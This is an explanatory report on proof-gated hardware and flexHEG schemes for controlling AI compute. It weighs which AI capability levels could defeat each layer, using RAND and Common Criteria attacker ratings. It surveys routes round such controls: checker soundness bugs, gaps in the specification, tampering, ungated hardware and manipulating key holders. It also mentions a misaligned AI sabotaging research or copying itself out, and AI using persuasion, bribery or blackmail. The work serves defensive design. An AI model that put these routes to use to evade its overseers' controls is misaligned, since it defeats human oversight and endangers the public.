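# Which AI capability levels defeat which layers of proof-gated hardware enforcement

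## What proof-gated hardware is and what each side claims for it

Proof-gated hardware carries out a restricted action only when the request includes a machine-checkable mathematical proof that the action meets a safety rule. The hardware might be an AI chip, a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a chip factory, and the part that refuses unproved requests is called the gate. The idea comes from AI safety research, where most work tries to make AI systems behave well through training. A gate should work whether or not that training succeeded, because it checks the proof regardless of who sent it.

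Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest claim for gates in *Provably safe systems*, where they argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. Critics answer that such an AI would bypass the proof. The designers of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a scheme for AI chips, take a position between these two and promise much less than impossibility. All of these schemes are still proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro say that some of their components do not yet exist, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual.

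### Proofs, and programs that carry them

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each line either is an axiom (a starting assumption from a short list) or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The most familiar rule allows B to be added once A and "if A then B" are both in the list. Suppose line 40 is "this program writes only to memory addresses below 1,000" and line 41 is "if this program writes only to memory addresses below 1,000, it cannot alter the stored keys". Line 42 can then be "this program cannot alter the stored keys". A computer can check line 42 by comparing strings of symbols, so the check doesn't depend on what "key" means.

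Finding a proof can require a huge search. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2^100 strings of length 100, about 10^30, and useful proofs are far longer. If someone guesses a good halfway statement, two searches of 2^50 strings replace the single one, for a total of roughly 2 × 10^15. AI systems are useful here because they guess well. Checking a proof still takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a proof language whose 300-line Python checker has a running time proportional to the proof's length. People who trust the checker don't need to understand a proof or trust its author.

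In the late 1990s the computer scientist George Necula built a security method called proof-carrying code on this lopsidedness. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated property, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Early applications were narrow, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the method more widely, arguing that machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to produce. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification (the formal statement of what the code must satisfy), writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would write the specification with AI assistance, and AI could do the other three tasks but would never write the program that checks the proof.

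The fourth task looked like the bottleneck in 2023, but progress since then has been fast. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

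### One request at a gated GPU

For example, an AI that nobody trusts might have a program to run on a GPU, the type of chip on which most advanced AI runs. The GPU has a gate whose specification requires that a program access only the memory allotted to it and stop within a set number of steps.

The AI writes the program and searches for a proof that the program meets the specification. The search may take seconds or weeks, and the AI does all the computation for it. The AI then sends the program and the proof to the chip.

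The gate now builds the sentence that needs proving by inserting the program it has received into its stored specification. If the AI could supply this sentence, it could send a valid proof of something true but irrelevant. The proof checker then examines each line of the proof. If every line follows and the last line matches the sentence the gate built, the chip runs exactly the program it received. Otherwise, it runs nothing. After a refusal, the AI can try again any number of times, with a repaired proof or a different program. The gate can also record which programs have passed, so that each needs checking only once.

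Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, designed a software gate of this kind, in which every action of an AI agent has to carry a proof. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that caps commitments at 2,000 euros, requires hotels to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address it found in a fraudulent email. Both attempts fail because the statement to be proved is false, so no proof gets through. The gate blocks them without detecting the commission or the fraud. Ciliberto and colleagues say that the family and the agency must still trust the small checker, the open software around it, and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do in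 the world.

An observer learns less from a refusal than from an acceptance, because a gate may refuse a safe program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, so nobody could give a gate the proof. The paper's general theorem is that if a set of rules accepts programs only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time, and accepts no unsafe program, it also fails to accept some safe ones. Such cases were rare among random programs in the paper's simulations, but somebody can build them deliberately.

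Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because real computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated somehow, and a capable enough AI may find out how. But a refusal shows only that the AI sent no valid proof, not that none exists. Finiteness does not close this gap in practice. A limit on running time makes every such safety question decidable, as Pérez-Acle shows, but a checker that is never wrong must then run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. A working gate will turn away harmless requests, and how many depends on how the specification is written and how good the AI is at proving things.

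The scheme extends to machines that make physical things. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use an AI to design a virus, have a laboratory synthesise its DNA, and release it from drones. Each stage would have a gate. The design software would release only designs with a safety proof, data centres would run only certified AI programs, and neither the synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof. The request to a synthesiser is a DNA sequence, rather than a program as it is for a GPU, so the specification has to define formally which sequences are dangerous. That is much harder to write down than a limit on memory. A gate at the chip factory is especially important to the scheme because it would stop the sale of new GPUs that lack gates of their own.

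### Provable contracts and the more modest flexHEG

Tegmark and Omohundro use "provable contract" as the general term for secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before an action takes place. The name plays on blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that release a payment when coded conditions are met. A provable contract can control a motor or a chip as well as a payment, and it can accept evidence other than a full proof, such as a cryptographic signature. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro says the contract executes the proposed action "if and only if" the proof passes the check.

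The rules sometimes need changing, and anyone who can change them can open the gate. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add provable meta-contracts, which formally constrain how other contracts are created or modified. One meta-contract might set the voting procedure for updating a rule, and another might require every contract to respect local law. At the top of the hierarchy, they imagine one that encodes basic human values. They would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains.

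Which programs could run on a gated GPU depends heavily on the rule it enforces. Some of the rules Tegmark and Omohundro suggest are undemanding, such as a chip that works only in certain places, a program with an expiry date, or a processor that halts unless its overseers keep sending it cryptographic tokens. Enforcing these doesn't require knowing how a neural network works inside. For rules about what an AI will do, they make a prediction they call controversial, that the powerful programs carrying such proofs will mostly not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover the knowledge, and AI tools would then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. If that rewriting fails, a strict gate would block the systems people most want to run.

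In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined Dalrymple, Skalse and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a range of approaches that combine a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that connects the two. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in an essay also called *Provably Safe AI*, describe the 2023 proposal as one of these approaches.

David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, originated FlexHEG, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the main reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that puts an AI chip and an auditable second chip, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof casing called the secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and can apply rules to it. A job doesn't need to come with a full mathematical proof. The guarantee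 processor can instead measure the work itself, for instance by counting the operations used to train a model, or require a valid licence. Owners can also use it only to show others what their chips have done, without giving it the power to block anything.

Dalrymple's first vision went further. Every chip would enforce an internationally agreed rulebook on its own, free of software bugs and immune to tampering, and no authority would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this are probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Malicious intent leaves no technical trace on a chip, and many safety properties are hard to define precisely. Because nobody could justify fully trusting an untried device, inspectors would also have to visit the chips, which requires a register of who owns them and where they are.

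The standard that replaced it is more economic than logical. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) requires only that circumvention cost most actors more than they gain from it in most circumstances. Let an attacker gain G from breaking the rule, spend C to do it, and lose L if inspectors find out, which happens with probability q. The attacker has no reason to try when C + qL > G. Sealed casings raise C, while inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers raise q. Scale also matters, because a thief who wants one secret file may need to defeat only one device, while a state that wants to escape a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions.

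Petrie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states, with rough numbers. In their simple model, an agreement holds if the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, value victory in the AI race at less than 1.5 times the existing balance, and can detect defection quickly enough to keep a defector's chance of winning to 75% or less. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the argument does not depend on cheating being impossible.

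### Five layers

The walk through the gated GPU took a lot for granted, and what it took for granted falls into five layers.

- Logic: the proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the specification must rule out what people actually fear, and the cryptography behind signatures and licences must hold.
- Device: the physical chip, its firmware and its casing must go on doing what the logic requires while someone with tools, or with clever inputs, tries to make them do otherwise.
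- Production: the design team and the factory must turn out the chip that the proof describes, with no hidden flaw or addition.
- Coverage: every machine capable of the restricted action must have a gate. Otherwise an attacker uses ungated hardware and never meets the checker.
- People: those who run the hardware, hold the keys and write the rules must not open the gate for an attacker, whether by mistake, for money or under threat.

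An attacker needs only one route to the forbidden result, and that route may cross a single layer or avoid the gate altogether. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, quoting a lock-picker's remark that security is only as good as its weakest link. They conclude that physical security against a superintelligent adversary must also be provable.

### The claims in dispute

Proponents make five claims that evidence could support or undermine.

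- P1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood to a sound checker. Tegmark and Omohundro rest everything else on this. "Sound" means that the checker accepts only valid proofs, so a bug in the checker would defeat a particular gate without refuting the principle.
- P2. Gated hardware makes violations physically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro compare a program that breaks the rules on such hardware to a perpetual motion machine. Tegmark (2023), in an earlier talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, asked for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, because merely trying to prevent it is not enough against a superintelligent adversary.
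- P3. Tampering can be provably detected. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that sensors will catch every physically possible attack, after which the device would erase its keys or disable itself. They list this among their open research problems, so it is a forecast. The flexHEG literature is cooler about it: *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) rates physical defences as much less amenable to formal verification than software or the logical design of a chip.
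- P4. Gates on AI chips and chip factories limit what AI can do. For Tegmark and Omohundro, control of this sector can slow the advance of frontier AI. Petrie and colleagues claim somewhat less, namely that gates could govern the AI development that uses the most computing power.
- P5. Imperfect gates deter enough. This is Petrie and Aarne's cost standard, and it would fail if attackers could find a cheap method that works on many devices and escapes inspection.

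The critics' claims do not all come from critics.

- C1. Proofs cover a model, and the world may differ from it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules to prove things from. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which is otherwise deeply alarmed about superintelligence, makes the same objection: a proof about an AI's behaviour can fail because people were wrong about how the world works. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* the complaint is that the method moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches reality.
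- C2. Nobody can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Dickson argues that its wiring might differ from the design, or contain a backdoor, and that only intensive and continuous inspection could give any assurance.
- C3. An AI will use machines outside the gate. Petrie and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that motivated actors will always find some computing power without flexHEG, and that a state able to make chips could leave an agreement by making ungated ones. Omohundro likewise grants that people with untracked computers can run and modify whatever models they want, and so would put the checks where an AI's output meets the world.
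- C4. People can be manipulated. Tegmark and Omohundro say so themselves: they think it likely that advanced AI will be able to sway humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. For them this is a reason to build gates, since a human who approves each action is a target. The critics' point is that people still write the specification, hold the keys and staff the factory.
- C5. AI will help with verification too late. Dickson accepts that AI will get good at finding proofs. The hard part, on this view, is modelling the world, which has absorbed millions of hours of expert work already. More experts, even artificial ones, may not finish it, and an AI able to do so would be the superintelligence that the gates were supposed to restrain. Tegmark and Omohundro raise a related worry about their own plan, that AI may be able to turn its black-box knowledge into verifiable code only once it has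 reached human level.

P1 and C1 can both be true, because a perfect checker will pass a valid proof about a badly written rule. P2 and C2 conflict, because impossibility is a claim about a particular physical machine, and it is only as well supported as the evidence that this machine matches the one in the proof. The two sides agree on most of the facts behind C3 and C4 but disagree about how much those facts weaken the scheme.

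A more capable attacker also affects P5 but not P1, which is the same for a student and a superintelligence. P5 depends on C in the inequality, which is the price of skilled labour, equipment and time, and an AI that supplies the skill cheaply lowers that price.

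## How to rate an attacker's capability

How much AI lowers the cost of an attack depends on how much of that cost is spent on skill. Security specialists have two established ways to break down what an attack requires. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers by the resources they can bring. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, scores individual attacks by the effort they take. Together they supply most of what is needed to rate an AI, although neither was designed for that purpose.

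### RAND's five operational capacities

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) asked what it would take to stop someone from stealing an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five "operational capacities". Each describes a single operation, because the same state may run a hundred routine operations a year and only a handful of top-priority ones.

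| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, opportunistic professional | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
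| OC4, routine state operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

OC5 matters most for claims about gates. It covers operations with up to roughly the capability of 1,000 people experienced in a variety of professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations. Their expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They work on the one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also have infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications.

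RAND's researchers acknowledge that attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, existing access and infrastructure, and that a single scale simplifies these differences. OC3, for example, includes both a disgruntled employee with a building pass and a criminal group of ten. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same.

Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, and in 2024 judged that nobody could yet build one. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $1 billion ceiling on a single OC5 attack.

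The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off even the strongest attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they know about never become public. Anyone who rates a gate against a state therefore relies on thin public evidence and divided expert opinion.

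In March 2026 a cross-industry task force published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft keeps RAND's OC5 attacker and concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft also adds a new attacker, a misaligned AI that sabotages research or copies itself out, and classes it as a distinct kind of insider threat. It has no measures aimed specifically at this attacker, since defences against states address many of the same threats.

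That addition is important for gates because an AI that submits jobs to a gated chip is already a user of the chip. RAND's lower categories, except for OC3's insiders, assume an outsider with no foothold in the target organisation.

### Scoring a single attack

Laboratories that certify products under Common Criteria rate how hard a weakness is to exploit by adding up points for the attack's requirements. They call the total the "attack potential". The method is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the two versions have the same content.

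Common Criteria (2022) names five factors, and its example table gives these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
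| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Only certain teams at the manufacturer have "sensitive" knowledge, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity measures how much access to the device the attack needs and how hard it is to get that access unnoticed. A total below 10 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. A product that passes the most demanding assessment can still have known weaknesses, as long as exploiting each one would take a Beyond High attack.

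Consider a hypothetical attack that makes one sealed, gated chip run a job it should refuse. A human team needs five months and specialists from several fields. It also needs sensitive design information, moderately difficult access to the chip, and laboratory equipment that it can buy. If the team has an AI as good as a leading specialist in each field, proficient technicians can do the bench work without the human specialists, and the attack takes three weeks. Assuming anyone can buy the AI, it counts as standard equipment.

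| Factor | Human team | Team with expert AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 15 | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 38 (Beyond High) | 22 (High) |

The chip is the same in both columns, but a laboratory that could have certified it at the top level before the AI existed would have to refuse that certification afterwards.

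The cut from five months to three weeks, about sevenfold, is an assumption, and measured gains are smaller. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program used for training an AI model, with help from either an older or a newer model. Those with the newer model matched the others' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If the chip attack sped up by the same factor and still needed all its specialists, it would take just under three months and score 33, well inside Beyond High. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so its result is not an upper limit on how much AI adds to human work.

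The last three factors set a minimum score. An attacker with unlimited skill who worked instantly would score nothing for time and expertise, but the attack would still score 15 points, which rates as Moderate. Designers can raise this minimum, which gives proponents of gates a real argument that does not depend on mathematical proof. If an attack requires critical design knowledge, difficult access and bespoke equipment, those factors alone total 28 points, and the attack rates as Beyond High however skilled the attacker is.

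AI can still lower the minimum indirectly. It might work out a secret design from published material, talk an employee into granting access, or earn the money to hire a laboratory. Common Criteria allows for some of this. It says that expertise or equipment can often replace time, and it instructs evaluators to count the lower-scoring combination. It also says that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The totals are best read as rankings, since nobody has shown that an attack rated 44 is twice as difficult as one rated 22.

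The basic score is also a poor guide to how many devices an attacker can defeat. To address this, smart card evaluators score discovering an attack separately from repeating it on another card. In a comparison of the two methods by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, time counts for at most 6 points in discovery and 10 in repetition. AI should help most with discovery, which somebody has to do only once. Repetition may still require a technician to work on every chip, and this labour would be most of the cost for a state that wants to free 100,000 of them. Obtaining devices to practise on is another expense, which the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, scores as a separate factor in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

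### Four levels, with physical reach rated separately

Neither RAND's categories nor Common Criteria has a place for an AI attacker that has a specialist's skill and thousands of copies but can't physically handle hardware. This report therefore defines its own four levels below, based on RAND's categories and the expertise factor in Common Criteria, for use in later comparisons.

| Level | Definition | Nearest equivalent |
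|---|---|---|
| 1, assisted person | A competent professional helped by AI, or an AI of about that skill | OC2; "proficient" |
| 2, expert | An AI that matches a leading individual specialist in the trade concerned and can run in many copies | The skill of an OC3 team; "expert" |
| 3, state programme | An AI that matches a top state operation of about 1,000 specialists working for years | The skill and organisation of OC5 |
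| 4, superhuman | An AI better than any human organisation in the trade, still bound by mathematics and physics | None |

Physical reach gets its own rating, because a level 4 AI without it could understand a sealed casing perfectly but have no way to touch it. An attacker may only be able to send data, may act through people it hires or deceives, or may have its own robots and factories. RAND's OC5 combines skill with buildings, agents and wiretaps. Here, OC5's skill, organisation and unpublished knowledge belong to level 3, and the rest counts as physical reach.

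The step from level 2 to level 3 is larger than it looks. A thousand copies of an expert AI could match the 1,000 person-years of work that an OC5 operation has each year. But OC5 specialists know things that nobody has published, and copies that learned from public material would have to rediscover them. An OC5 operation also draws on many professions, while copies of one model share the same gaps and will probably miss the same mistakes. And more workers can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for a factory to deliver a test chip.

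States have also already paid for much of their capability. RAND points out that an estimate such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a web browser is misleading for a state, because it can reuse tools it built for earlier operations at little extra cost. An AI that starts from nothing has to pay the full cost the first time.

States have other advantages that are hard to gain by reasoning alone. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked experts to rate 44 ways of stealing an AI company's research secrets (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). The experts considered tampering with the hardware supply chain much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the physical access, manufacturer relationships or lasting presence it requires. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), defenders who want SL5 protection also need authorities and capabilities that only a government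 has.

However, a thousand experts may not need the capability of a state programme to defeat a gate. The same ratings list deceiving employees, using exposed passwords and exploiting misconfigured systems as feasible even for an OC1 amateur, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. A level 1 attack on a gate's owner might therefore succeed even if the gate's casing could withstand a level 3 attack.

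### Different levels in different trades

An AI has separate capability levels in proof-writing, finding software flaws, chip design, robotics and persuasion, and these can be far apart. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper still calls it bad at software engineering.

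Much of the unevenness depends on whether a computer can check the answer. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works well in mathematics and coding and poorly where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, models were asked to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

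The same pattern probably holds for attacks. When attackers can copy software and run it at home, they quickly learn whether each attempt worked, so AI should improve fast at attacking such software. If a sealed device destroys its keys when someone makes a mistake, the attacker has to buy a new device after each failed attempt, so training on that feedback would be slow and expensive.

### Where the AI of late 2026 stands

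METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that pace, going from one working day to one working year would take about eight doublings, or 32 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Time horizons are also hard to convert into capability levels. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would mean that AI can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would.

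Tests on ordinary work suggest lower capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

This evidence puts the best models at level 1 in most desk work, where they are useful to a competent person but unreliable alone, and at level 2 or higher in parts of mathematics and coding. General tests can't establish a model's level in a narrow trade such as attacking firmware, and they provide almost no evidence about physical reach.

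The level could rise soon. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On the ladder, the superhuman AI researcher would be at about level 3 in a single trade, AI research. The more general AI would be at level 2 or better in nearly every trade, and whether its copies together reached level 3 would depend on how fast they could make up for what states already know.

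Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculate a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A surprise of this size is a reason both to expect faster progress and to doubt the models, which the forecasters say may contain errors. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Other forecasters disagree more widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that many sceptics remain.

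The forecasts are mostly about desk work. Lifland and colleagues describe the second milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so AI could reach it while still having to hire or deceive people for physical work. Chip designers can't wait to see which forecasts are right because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, hardware security features take years to develop. A gate whose design began in December 2026 would probably enter service after most of these dates had passed.

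## The proof checker, the specification and the cryptography

Designers can write out a gate's logic long before any factory makes the chip. Let a be the requested action and π the proof that arrives with it. Safe(a) is the sentence the gate builds by inserting a into its specification. The rule is:

run a only if Check(π, Safe(a)) = accept

This rule prevents harm only if three conditions hold. Safe(a) must follow from the axioms whenever the checker accepts. If Safe(a) is true, a must be harmless in the world. The device must also be using the checker and specification that its overseers approved, which it normally confirms by verifying a digital signature. An attacker who can only send data can try to break any of these conditions.

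### Bugs in the checker

A single soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of a false sentence, is enough to defeat a gate completely. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an attacker who gets a false sentence such as 0 = 1 past the checker can add a few valid lines to derive Safe(a) for any a. The same proof will work on every gate that uses the same checker.

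The main defence is to keep the checker small. Most proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, pass every proof through a core called the kernel, so that a mistake elsewhere in the program can't create a false theorem. Metamath needs very little code because its only real operation is to substitute expressions for variables. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a 300-line checker, and Omohundro has pointed to another of 350 lines that checks all 40,000 theorems in Metamath's library in a few seconds. A careful programmer can read a program this short in a day.

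Kernels for richer languages are much larger, and people have found soundness bugs in them. Developers of Coq, a widely used proof assistant, reported in 2020 that critical bugs had been found about once a year on average. Experts found those bugs without the help of 2026 AI. We should expect a gate built on a kernel of that size to contain more of them, and an AI at level 2 could look for them with only a copy of the code and no physical reach.

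Even a 300-line Python checker depends on an interpreter, an operating system and a processor, any of which could make a correct checker give a wrong answer. The code that builds Safe(a) also has to be right. A serious gate would therefore put the checker in a simple circuit, or in code verified down to the machine instructions. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, as a precedent for verification on this scale, and say it took people "gargantuan effort".

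A formal proof that the checker is correct needs its own checker, so the chain has to end with a program that people read themselves. The axioms raise a similar problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) restates Gödel's incompleteness result that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This is a small worry for a gate because mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without meeting a contradiction, and rules about a finite chip that runs for a limited number of steps need much weaker axioms.

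Designers can also require several checkers, written by different people, to accept the same proof. The attacker then needs one file that all of them wrongly accept. If the checkers have unrelated bugs, the others will usually reject a proof that exploits a bug in one. A shared mistake is still a danger, for instance if every author misread the same clause of the language's manual or if every checker receives the same wrongly built sentence. Extra checkers also make the gate less reliable for honest users, since a fault in any one can block a valid request.

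A small kernel with several independent checkers may contain no soundness bug, in which case a level 4 attacker has no advantage over a level 1 attacker. Defenders can use the same AI as the attacker to search for bugs before the factory makes the chip. They have to succeed only once, because the checker doesn't need to change when the rules do. Engineers can therefore realistically build a sound checker, to which no AI can prove a falsehood (claim P1).

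### What the specification leaves out

Dickson's example of the limits of verification is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. By the estimates Dickson uses, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Dickson draws the general conclusion that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the best anyone can get for the physical world is a guarantee about a rough approximation of it over a short period. (Whether the device matches its own description is a separate problem, which belongs to design and manufacture.)

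Many of the threats that worry people most are also too complex to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would mean simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context. A gate on a chatbot would have to predict who will see an answer and what they will do with it.

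Even a perfect model needs accurate data to start from. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same rate, a complete brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro disputes the point about physics. He argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have reliable formal models of fluids, elastic materials and chips. Critics answer that engineers rely on measurements to choose a different approximation for each problem. In one critic's example, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Omohundro may well be right about the fundamental laws, but a gate has to evaluate its rule in seconds or minutes, so it could not use a complete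 theory that takes centuries to apply to one virus.

Omohundro's better reply is that the gate doesn't have to predict harm. A biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesiser's gate would check only that a request is on it. That check is easy to specify and to prove. But it would restrict legitimate users, because no board can consider more than a tiny fraction of the 4^100 (about 10^60) possible sequences of just 100 letters. A whitelist would suit a machine that makes a fixed range of products. In a research laboratory the board would have to approve new sequences every week, and the gate would be only as good as the board's judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of banned sequences is far more convenient than a whitelist, but an attacker with enough biological skill to design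 something new would get past it.

Omohundro proposes coarse rules that every program should satisfy, such as staying within its memory, finishing its run and keeping private information private. Physical machines would have equally simple rules, such as that a vehicle must not hit things. Omohundro believes that coarse rules are enough to prevent existential disasters and that finer ones can come later. Engineers can choose to build only systems designed to be easy to verify, so they don't need a method that can verify every program, which critics often correctly say is impossible.

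A commenter on Dickson's essay who supports proof-carrying code accepts most of this but still finds the larger proposals unrealistic. In the commenter's example, a program exchanges normal messages with a database server on the internet, and the messages together happen to trigger an unknown flaw in the server. To rule this out, the specification would have to include the server's code and that of everything else the program might reach. The commenter thinks people could eventually prove a program secure against outside attack. Proving that it endangers nothing else is much harder, because someone first has to describe every way other things can go wrong.

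The standard way in formal methods to prevent harm that builds up over many steps is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every permitted action preserves, and that rules out harm for as long as it holds. Then no sequence of permitted actions can cause harm, however long it is. The spending cap in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract is an example. Under a cap of 2,000 euros, a gate that checked each payment separately might allow five payments of 500 euros, but a gate that requires the running total to stay at or below 2,000 refuses the fifth. This works because the gate can count everything the rule mentions, which it can't do if the rule is about the condition of a third party's server.

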